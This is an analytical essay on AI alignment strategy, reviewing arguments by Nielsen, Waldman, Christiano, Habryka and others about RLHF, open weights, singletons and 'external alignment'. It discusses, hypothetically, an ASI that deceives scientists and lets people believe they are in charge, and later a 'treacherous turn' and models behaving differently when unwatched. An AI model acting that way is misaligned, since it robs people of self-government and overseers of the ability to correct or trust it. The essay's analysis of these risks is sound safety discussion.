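Steve Randy Waldman's *Alignment is confinement* (2025), a response to Nielsen's essay of that year, starts from the same question of whose values count. Waldman warns that aligning an ASI with one faction might mean genocide for another. He then imagines that people somehow agree on a social welfare function, which scores every outcome by how good it is for everyone, and that an ASI tries to maximize the score. If mass death counted as a great loss, the ASI might hide any discovery that people could use to cause it. It might even deceive scientists so that they were less likely to make the discovery themselves.

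Such an ASI would manage human abilities instead of adding to them. Waldman compares it to a virtuous state that keeps a monopoly on anything people could use for coercion or destruction. People would resent this if they noticed, so an ASI that cared about their happiness might let them think they were in charge, like a parent who loses games to a child on purpose. He concludes that humans would be its pets.

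This partly answers Nielsen, because the ASI would keep recipes for ruin from people. But it would work only as long as no rival ASI revealed what the first was hiding, and people would lose their self-government. There is also a middle option between the two that *Alignment is confinement* offers, telling people everything and deceiving them forever. An ASI could openly refuse to help with a short list of subjects and help with everything else, much as governments keep the designs of nuclear weapons secret without pretending that the weapons don't exist. The list would be hard to keep short, though, because dangerous biology also has medical uses.

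### Why every system counts

Nielsen wrote in 2023 that alignment "must be done for all ASI systems, ever", which seemed to him to require all-seeing surveillance. He returned to the point in 2025 with a comparison to politics. Some libertarians and communists insist that nobody has tried real capitalism or real communism. Nielsen replies that a political order is bad if it has to be perfect to avoid terrible results.

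How fast the risk grows with the number of systems depends on whether they fail independently. For example, if 100 independent systems each have a 1 per cent chance of a ruinous failure (an invented figure, not Nielsen's), the chance that none fails is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent, so the chance of at least one failure is about 63 per cent. To bring that down to 1 per cent, developers would have to make every system about 100 times safer.

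| Situation, with a 1 per cent risk for each system | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|
| 100 independent systems | 63% |
| 100 systems, with half of each one's risk from a shared cause | 40% |
| 100 systems, with all of the risk from a shared cause | 1% |
| Five independent systems | 5% |
| Five new independent systems a year for 20 years | 63% |

Systems built by the same methods may share a flaw, in which case they will tend to fail together or not at all. This makes it less likely that at least one fails than if they failed independently. That lowers the risk from a recipe for ruin, since one leak could be as bad as a hundred. The effect on the risk of a machine takeover is mixed, because if all 100 systems turned on people at once, no aligned ones would be left to help.

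Having few developers also lowers the risk, but Nielsen's "ever" includes all the systems they build over time. Five developers who each build a new ASI every year would build 100 in 20 years. The risk would then be the same 63 per cent, unless they learned to make later systems safer, perhaps with help from earlier ones.

The calculation covers only accidental failures, but much of what Nielsen fears is deliberate. If just one of the 100 developers wants an ASI without guardrails, the chance that one will exist is close to 100 per cent, however careful the other 99 are and however good alignment techniques become.

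Whether one bad system is enough to cause a catastrophe is a separate question. *Six thoughts on AI safety*, a LessWrong post, argues that humanity could survive a misaligned superintelligence. In the comments, its author describes a world in which most AIs are aligned, a small fraction are not, and people always need a way to detect the bad ones. A reader replied that this places a very heavy burden of proof on the optimist, because the aligned AIs would need a timely, workable defence against every dangerous technology a misaligned one might develop. The reader is right if each of those technologies could end the world by itself, but if most of them would do serious but limited damage, humanity could survive some failures by the aligned majority.

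On this view, the outcome depends largely on how well the rest of the world can defend itself. Nielsen makes the same point with a comparison to matches. He wrote in 2025 that safety is a property of a system in a particular environment, and that nobody achieves fire safety by making "safe matches". In 2026 he added that people deal with fire through building materials, surveillance and institutions, and he called the idea of powerful and stably aligned AI systems "an oxymoron".

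Safety matches do exist, though. They light only on a special strip, which prevents many accidents but not arson. Technical alignment may similarly prevent harm that nobody intended but do much less about harm that somebody wants. The word "oxymoron" is also too strong. Nielsen's premises give good reason to expect that some powerful systems will be unaligned, but they don't show that keeping a particular system aligned is impossible.

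### Open source

If the spread of powerful systems is the problem, publishing their weights would seem to make it worse, and Nielsen took that view in 2023. He agreed that open source might help in the short term with fairness and with the tech industry's concentrated power. But he argued that in the long term the problem is that people will have too much power, so spreading it more widely will only add to the danger.

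Nielsen is more favourable to open source in two footnotes to the June 2025 postscript. In one, he "somewhat reluctantly" supports open-source frontier models because outsiders can test them more openly and aggressively. Companies test their closed models themselves or rely on outside organisations, which get limited access and want to stay on good terms with the companies. In the other, he includes open source, "tentatively and with low confidence", among the strategies that move power away from AI companies, although he notes that it still favours people with technical skill.

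This is hard to reconcile with the main text of the same essay, which quotes Esvelt's group warning that releasing the weights of more capable future models will spread the means to cause pandemics, "no matter how robustly safeguarded". It also seems to conflict with his 2026 complaint about the open release of Evo 2. He could hold both positions by supporting open release now and opposing it once models become dangerous enough. But nobody can withdraw published weights, so someone would have to recognise that a model is too dangerous before releasing it. Companies could provide much of the benefit for testing without publishing weights, by giving independent testers full access. Open source is harder to replace as a check on the companies' power, and here Nielsen's fears of concentrated power and of widespread power support opposite policies.

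### If one ASI comes to dominate

Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher and a colleague of Nielsen's at Astera, argued that alignment is the goal after all in the case of a "singleton", an ASI so dominant that nobody can challenge it. This is a serious objection, because a dominant ASI could prevent anyone from building a rival. People would then need to align one system extremely well instead of every system ever built.

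Nielsen replies that he never denied that alignment is a goal. He calls it a subsidiary one and expects that plenty of people will always work on it. He also thinks the focus on alignment has probably made a singleton less likely, but would make it arrive sooner if it does happen. He admits that the issue is "genuinely very complicated".

Nielsen's reply is about whether alignment needs more researchers, so it does not answer Byrnes's main point. It also assumes that companies will pay for the right kind of alignment. Companies competing for customers have good reasons to make a product polite and obedient, but the owner of an unchallenged ASI would no longer need customers. Nielsen gives a better answer in the same postscript, where he describes the exception as an organisation with an aligned ASI rising to "totalitarian dominance". Even perfect obedience would not make that safe for everybody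 else. A singleton also looks less likely while rivals are only months behind, unless the leader suddenly widens its lead.

Another reader of the 2025 essay suggested aligning ASI to a principle, such as not developing technologies that human institutions cannot keep up with. The reader argued that people have often foreseen dangers early. Physicists thought of a nuclear chain reaction before anyone had discovered fission, and biologists have warned about mirror bacteria, which nobody has made. These would be built from mirror images of normal molecules, and some scientists think immune systems would fail to recognise them. Nielsen himself reports that many of the scientists who had been working towards mirror life published a warning in 2024 and publicly gave up the work.

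Foresight can also fail. Nielsen opens his 2026 essay with Castle Bravo, an American thermonuclear test of 1954. The designers expected a blast of 6 megatons and got 15, because they wrongly assumed that one of the two kinds of lithium in the bomb would take no part in the reaction. An ASI might make fewer such mistakes. The bigger weakness is that every developer would have to adopt the proposal, and those who did would be selling a product that refuses some profitable work. The proposal would need either a law that all developers obey or a dominant ASI to enforce it.

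Chris Leong made the most ambitious case for alignment in a comment on Nielsen's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. Leong argued that better institutions and protective technologies are imperfect and "only buy time", whereas an aligned ASI, if it were possible, could come closer to perfection than any human institution and so provide a stable long-term solution. Someone else objected that such an ASI would have to dissolve existing institutions, which would resist. One suggested solution was to instruct the ASI to preserve them and to intervene only against threats nearly as severe as extinction.

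Nielsen's 2026 essay contains an answer to Leong, though he did not write it as one. He argues that no civilization can solve the alignment problem once and for all. Even if ASIs wiped out humanity, he writes, they would have to worry about their own successors going rogue. That is a good reason to doubt any permanent solution, but an aligned ASI might handle the problem of its successors much better than human institutions could. Leong's case therefore depends on whether people can build such an ASI before somebody builds a worse one, and more time would help with that too.

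## Which safety work the argument favours

### The alignment dilemma

In his 2023 notes, Nielsen uses the term "alignment dilemma" for the choice facing people who fear ASI and could work on aligning it. They can do practical alignment work, believing that humanity has no chance of building safe systems without it, or they can refuse, believing that the work hastens an almost certainly bad outcome and does little or nothing to make a good one more likely.

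Nielsen's dilemma is harsher than the common claim that alignment work speeds AI up, because doing the work and not doing it both look bad to a person who takes the risk seriously. Someone could accept the simpler claim and still do the work, if they thought safer systems were worth an earlier arrival. Nielsen wrote that he was "genuinely torn", and he disliked how the dilemma divides people who ought to be allies over a guess about the future.

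Part of Nielsen's difficulty was that a researcher who avoids practical alignment work gives up the quickest way to learn. Researchers who train real systems soon find out whether an idea works. Without that check, people who only philosophise about ASI can easily fool themselves. He credits abstract work with some important ideas, including existential risk itself, but thinks progress is far easier on concrete problems.

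### How alignment work speeds AI up

Nielsen argued in 2023 that newspapers would still be giving AI little attention if ChatGPT had behaved like Tay, Microsoft's foul-mouthed chatbot of 2016. He credited RLHF with making ChatGPT polite, which users, governments and the media welcomed. ChatGPT became one of the fastest-adopted consumer products in history, and in his 2025 account, that success helped set off a race to ASI.

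Nielsen compares alignment work to developing the mechanism that controls when a nuclear bomb explodes. If bombs went off at random, nobody would build them. He concludes that most concrete alignment work is also capabilities work, and that people have sometimes made bad funding decisions because they treat the two as opposites. But the comparison also shows a benefit of alignment work, since once bombs exist, everybody is safer if they don't go off by accident.

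In 2026 Nielsen added that Tay's failure gave OpenAI and Anthropic a reason to develop RLHF and Constitutional AI, a method that trains a model to follow written principles. But Paul Christiano, one of the pioneers of RLHF, first wrote about the approach in 2015, before Tay, and began working on it at OpenAI in 2017 as a first step towards harder alignment problems. RLHF became commercially important only later. A researcher therefore can't always tell which safety work will later help sell a product.

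### Christiano's defence

About two months after ChatGPT's release, Christiano (2023) explained in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* why he still stood behind his RLHF work from 2017 to 2020. He thinks researchers can't do much about harder alignment problems until they have tried the basic solutions. Building RLHF let them see where it fails, which is better evidence than arguing about where it might. RLHF also shares components with more ambitious proposals such as debate, in which AI systems argue with each other to help a person judge an answer. He also argues that a field that avoided everything that might make AI useful would have no practice at turning alignment proposals into working systems.

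Christiano's response to the charge that he sped up AI is that RLHF mattered little to companies' revenues at the time. He says that training a model to imitate good examples worked nearly as well, and that other people would have developed RLHF as it became more valuable. He adds that safety researchers are a small share of the people working on AI and aren't trying to accelerate it. He also thinks it is unwise to slow AI down by leaving it bad at doing what people want. He compares this to opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and voters reject new ones.

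Delay might also backfire. If chatbots had stayed crude, people would have underestimated the models behind them for longer and then caught up more abruptly. Christiano expects most of the useful safety work to happen when researchers can study systems that are close to dangerous. He estimates that these effects cancel most of the benefit of a delay.

Some critics worried that RLHF hides faults by teaching models to avoid behaviour that looks bad. Christiano answers that researchers can still train models without RLHF when they want to study those faults, and that without RLHF companies would have covered them up with cruder fixes. He grants that most of the benefits he lists would be unreal if this whole approach to alignment can't work, but he doesn't think anyone has shown that it can't. He defends only RLHF research that addresses real failures.

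In a footnote added later, partly in reply to Nielsen, Christiano guessed "wildly" that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a per cent while he was doing it. He thought this might have brought powerful AI a few days closer. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3 per cent of four years is about four days.

### Would others have done it anyway?

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed in the comments on Christiano's post. He argued that RLHF was almost the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He thought ChatGPT had done as much for AI research as an extra $10 billion of investment, largely by starting a race between Google and Microsoft. He also questioned whether RLHF was bound to happen, since the only other leading lab to have built its own system for it was Anthropic, and many of Anthropic's staff had come from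 OpenAI.

Christiano replied that the model behind ChatGPT was much stronger than GPT-3, that anyone could use it through a simple chat window, and that the public had not noticed how far AI had come. He thought people would have noticed by the release of GPT-4 at the latest. He also thought a chatbot trained on examples of good dialogue would have had much the same effect, and that the ChatGPT team would have arrived at RLHF, or something equally good, without him.

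The two disagreed less about money than it first seemed. Habryka guessed that the world would invest between $200 billion and $500 billion in AI in 2023, which made $10 billion only 2 to 5 per cent of the total, and Christiano accepted that. They still disagreed about how much ChatGPT had sped up powerful AI. Christiano estimated that powerful AI would have arrived one to four weeks later if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT. Habryka estimated eight to 16 weeks, because he thought the extra money would go more directly into building human-level AI. He also feared that a race between two huge companies would make regulation harder. These are guesses about the effect of ChatGPT as a whole, so the part due to RLHF is smaller, and Christiano's own share is smaller still.

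Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, soon provided something like a natural experiment. Habryka believed, based on a guess by Gwern Branwen, that Microsoft had trained it with the next best method after RLHF, and he judged the result "economically unviable". Another commenter answered that Microsoft had done the training badly, since Sydney repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not. Sydney is therefore weak evidence, because both the training method and the quality of the training are in doubt.

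In *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, the AI safety company Conjecture criticises the general form of Christiano's argument. Conjecture says it is dangerous to assume that advancing capabilities hardly matters if others will soon do the same. Markets approach efficiency only under heavy competition, so a profitable idea can go unused for some time. This is a fair point about the years when Christiano did the work, but it has less force today, when many well-funded companies are looking for the same improvements.

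Nielsen admired the honesty of Christiano's post but thought Christiano was "only partially facing up" to how much his work would hasten ASI. In 2026 Nielsen still called the post "thoughtful but unconvincing". His reason, given in the 2025 postscript, is that better alignment techniques will keep making more powerful systems acceptable to customers, governments and the media, as RLHF did for ChatGPT. This explains how alignment work can speed AI up, but it doesn't show that AI would have come later without Christiano, so it doesn't answer his main defence.

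Nielsen's claim is stronger if he means the whole field, though the field's effect isn't simply the sum of each researcher's. If 50 safety researchers had each brought ASI three days closer, for example, the sum would be about five months. That would be too high if the researchers had depended on one another's work. As one commenter on Christiano's post observed, if a company needed both of its founders, each can claim credit for all of it, and the claims come to twice the real total. The sum would be too low if researchers could replace one another, because losing any one of them would change little, while losing all of them might change a lot. Christiano's estimate of a few days could therefore be right for him but a poor guide to the combined effect of alignment researchers.

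### From dilemma to advice

By June 2025 Nielsen was mostly no longer torn. In the postscript to that year's essay, he writes that "at the margin it almost never makes sense to work on market-supplied safety". He uses "market-supplied safety" to mean safety that companies provide anyway because customers, investors or governments reward it, and he puts most alignment work in that class. "At the margin" limits the claim to what one more person would add, so he isn't proposing that everyone stop.

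Nielsen explains the mistake he sees by comparing alignment to arm strength for a swimmer who hopes to make the Olympic team. Strengthening weak arms helps for a while, but someone who pursues arm strength for its own sake ends up as a weightlifter. In his view, alignment is likewise a subsidiary goal, and the primary one is making ASI safe for humanity. In a footnote, he imagines somebody paying the swimmer enormous sums to do bicep curls, which is roughly how he sees salaries at AI companies. The analogy shows that people can do too much alignment work, but not that they are doing too much now, since a swimmer whose arms are still too weak to finish the race should keep training them.

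As AI companies grow, they spend more on alignment, and Nielsen thinks people come to mistake the size of that effort for its importance. He has heard employees say that only people inside the major companies can contribute meaningfully to safety. He suspects the companies produce such beliefs, partly by hiring people whose views already suit them.

This advice is hard to reconcile with his criticism of Christiano. Nielsen now argues that the world always has plenty of people willing to serve the interests of capital. If so, a company can replace an alignment researcher who leaves, and ASI arrives at about the same time either way. A researcher who stays therefore does little harm, and the best reason to leave is that they could do more good elsewhere. That is a reasonable case for changing jobs, but it gives much less support to his harsher claim that many alignment researchers at OpenAI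 and Anthropic have made extinction more likely. He could defend that claim by pointing to their combined effect, but then one person's resignation would achieve little.

The 2026 essay explains better why companies provide some kinds of safety and neglect others. Crashes do airlines heavy and visible damage, and deaths per passenger have fallen by a factor of about 50 in 50 years. Nielsen once asked the deputy head of safety at a major airline what he would change if he could change anything. He chose backward-facing seats, which are very slightly safer but which passengers hate. Markets are much worse at preventing harm that takes decades to appear, as with asbestos, or that falls on other people, as with pollution. Nielsen expects many of the harms from ASI to be of these kinds. A company will take credit for a drug that its AI designed, but he doubts it will accept blame when somebody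 uses another firm's model, built on the same know-how, to design something deadly.

### What to do instead

Nielsen proposes that researchers ask whether their work makes AI companies "more central and powerful" or builds capacity elsewhere in society, especially for governance and defence. He thinks the second kind of work is nearly always better at the margin. He names several approaches of that kind, which overlap a good deal.

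| Approach | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Differential technological development | Speeding up protective technologies and holding back dangerous ones; Bostrom introduced the term in 2002 |
| d/acc | A proposal by Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, to favour technologies that help people defend themselves without centralising power |
| Coceleration | Nielsen's own term, from 2024, for speeding up safety along with capabilities |
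| Governance | Laws, norms and institutions that control how people develop and use technology |
| Slowdown or pause | Delaying more capable AI so that defences and institutions can catch up |
| External alignment | Nielsen's 2026 term for making the world outside an AI system safe |

External alignment is the broadest of these, and Nielsen models it on fire safety. He notes that the fire code is expensive and widely disliked, but it protects everyone. A similar approach to pandemics might mean making buildings safer. He credits Carl Shulman with the observation that laboratory space built to contain dangerous germs costs within a small multiple of San Francisco property, very roughly $1,000 a square foot for either. He offers this half in jest, as a sign that a rich society could secure its buildings if biological disasters became bad enough.

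Fire is an encouraging model, but an optimistic one. Nielsen points out that defences against fire developed over millennia, and people had countless small fires to learn from, whereas the first engineered pandemic might be large.

### Three jobs under the test

Most alignment research at a leading lab fails the test. Nielsen believes nearly all of it also serves the company's business goals, and a more reliable model is a better product. A possible exception would be a lab researcher publishing a cheap way to detect hidden aims in any company's models, because regulators and outside scientists could use it too.

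The argument clearly favours screening DNA orders, in which companies that make DNA for customers check whether an order matches a dangerous sequence. This adds a barrier outside the AI companies, and it works whether the customer got the design from an aligned system, an unaligned one or a textbook. Screening also lets somebody watch what scientists are doing, which worries Nielsen. He suggests homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting it, so that a checker could screen an order without reading the design. Customers can still go to a supplier that doesn't screen, a weakness Nielsen also finds in alignment. But DNA suppliers need physical equipment and materials, which governments can regulate more easily than ideas.

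The test gives no clear answer for an outside evaluator who checks models for dangerous abilities and gives the results to the labs. This work builds expertise outside the companies, but a lab can also use a good result to reassure customers and governments, and so sell more. The problem is worse if, as Nielsen complains, evaluators get limited access and want to stay on good terms with the labs. The work strengthens governance if its findings bind the company, for example by stopping a release, but mostly strengthens the company if they appear only in a product announcement. Much also depends on who pays and whether the evaluator can publish without permission.

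The test is hard to apply because one job can do both things it contrasts. Nielsen admits to a version of this problem in his own work. As AI supplies more of the world's ingenuity, even people working on defence and governance will need to use it, which will probably strengthen the companies that sell it. He struggles with this day to day and asks readers for better ideas. A more workable test would compare how much a job adds on each side.

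### Do companies supply enough alignment?

Nielsen's advice depends on companies supplying enough alignment without extra help. They probably do for faults that customers can see, because no company wants to repeat Microsoft's embarrassment over its chatbot Tay. Nielsen notes, however, that although Elon Musk's chatbot Grok has safety training and filters, its developers tuned them differently from OpenAI's and Anthropic's. He suggests that Musk may want edgier customers, or may accept lower sales to change social norms.

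By Nielsen's own account of where markets fail, alignment work on hidden faults could be badly undersupplied. Christiano worries about a "treacherous turn", in which a system that has behaved well suddenly does harm too quickly for anyone to correct it. Nielsen likewise expects a growing share of AI systems' capabilities to be hidden and hard to align. Companies have strong reasons to make models that pass tests, but weaker reasons to find out whether the models behave equally well when nobody is watching, because customers can't easily see the difference. If so, his advice to work on non-market safety would include more alignment research than he suggests when he writes that such work "mostly doesn't mean alignment".

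Companies in a market also tend to learn from accidents. Nielsen's example is the de Havilland Comet, the first commercial jet, whose maker strengthened the cabin and windows after several of the aircraft broke up in flight. Companies can learn this way only while the damage is limited, and with an ASI they might not get a second chance.

### What people inside the labs think

In February 2026 Nielsen wrote that his argument "does not seem to have much traction at frontier AI companies". People who work on technical alignment usually reply that governance and policy need work too. He thinks these are only a small part of external alignment, because no law can change what nature allows. He also suspects that inside knowledge makes people at the labs harder to persuade, and cites Daniel Ellsberg's account of working with classified information. In that account, people given access to secrets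 first feel foolish for not having known them, then stop taking seriously anyone who lacks that access, and eventually can't learn from outsiders.

Pay and inside access can't be the whole explanation, though. In a footnote to the 2025 essay, Nielsen lists people who he believes made large financial sacrifices for AI safety. One is Christiano, who left OpenAI at the start of 2021 to return to theoretical research and still defends his work on RLHF. A few such people can't show why those who stayed believe what they do, but their choices fit the hope at the end of Nielsen's 2025 postscript that people respond to the truth as well as to incentives and power.

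### Three objections to the advice

One reader of the 2025 essay agreed that ASI could be dangerous whether or not it escapes control, but argued that the right strategy still depends on whether control is possible. If it is, companies and countries should coordinate how they develop ASI. If it isn't, they should consider a pause, try to make ASI benevolent from the start, or prepare to live alongside an ASI they can't control. This is a good objection, and it gives alignment research a value that Nielsen neglects, because even research that fails to make a system controllable can show people whether control is possible.

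Another reader saw America and China in an unchecked race, with alignment research as the only organised effort to make the outcome good for humans. The reader thought researchers might use AI to do decades of alignment work in months. Nielsen can reply that alignment is well organised because companies pay for it, and that the lack of organisation elsewhere is a reason to create it. The sooner ASI arrives, the weaker this reply is, since institutions take years to build. It is also weaker if one ASI comes to dominate, as Byrnes imagines.

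The same reader had trouble telling what Nielsen recommends, because the main text lists differential technological development, d/acc and coceleration without defining them. Nielsen does not claim to have a plan. His answer to "what to do instead?" begins "I wish I knew", and in 2026 he writes that "we're nowhere near having such a program". He defends working on ideas that look unrealistic today because a disaster could suddenly make governments willing to try them.

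That is sensible for institutions as a whole, but it doesn't much help someone choosing a job. It also seems to revive Nielsen's worry from 2023, that abstract work makes it easy to fool yourself. This is less of a worry than it looks because practical work can be done outside AI companies. For example, people who screen DNA orders can send in disguised dangerous sequences, count how many get through and improve the system. They get the quick feedback that he valued in alignment research, and they do little to make an AI company's products easier to sell.
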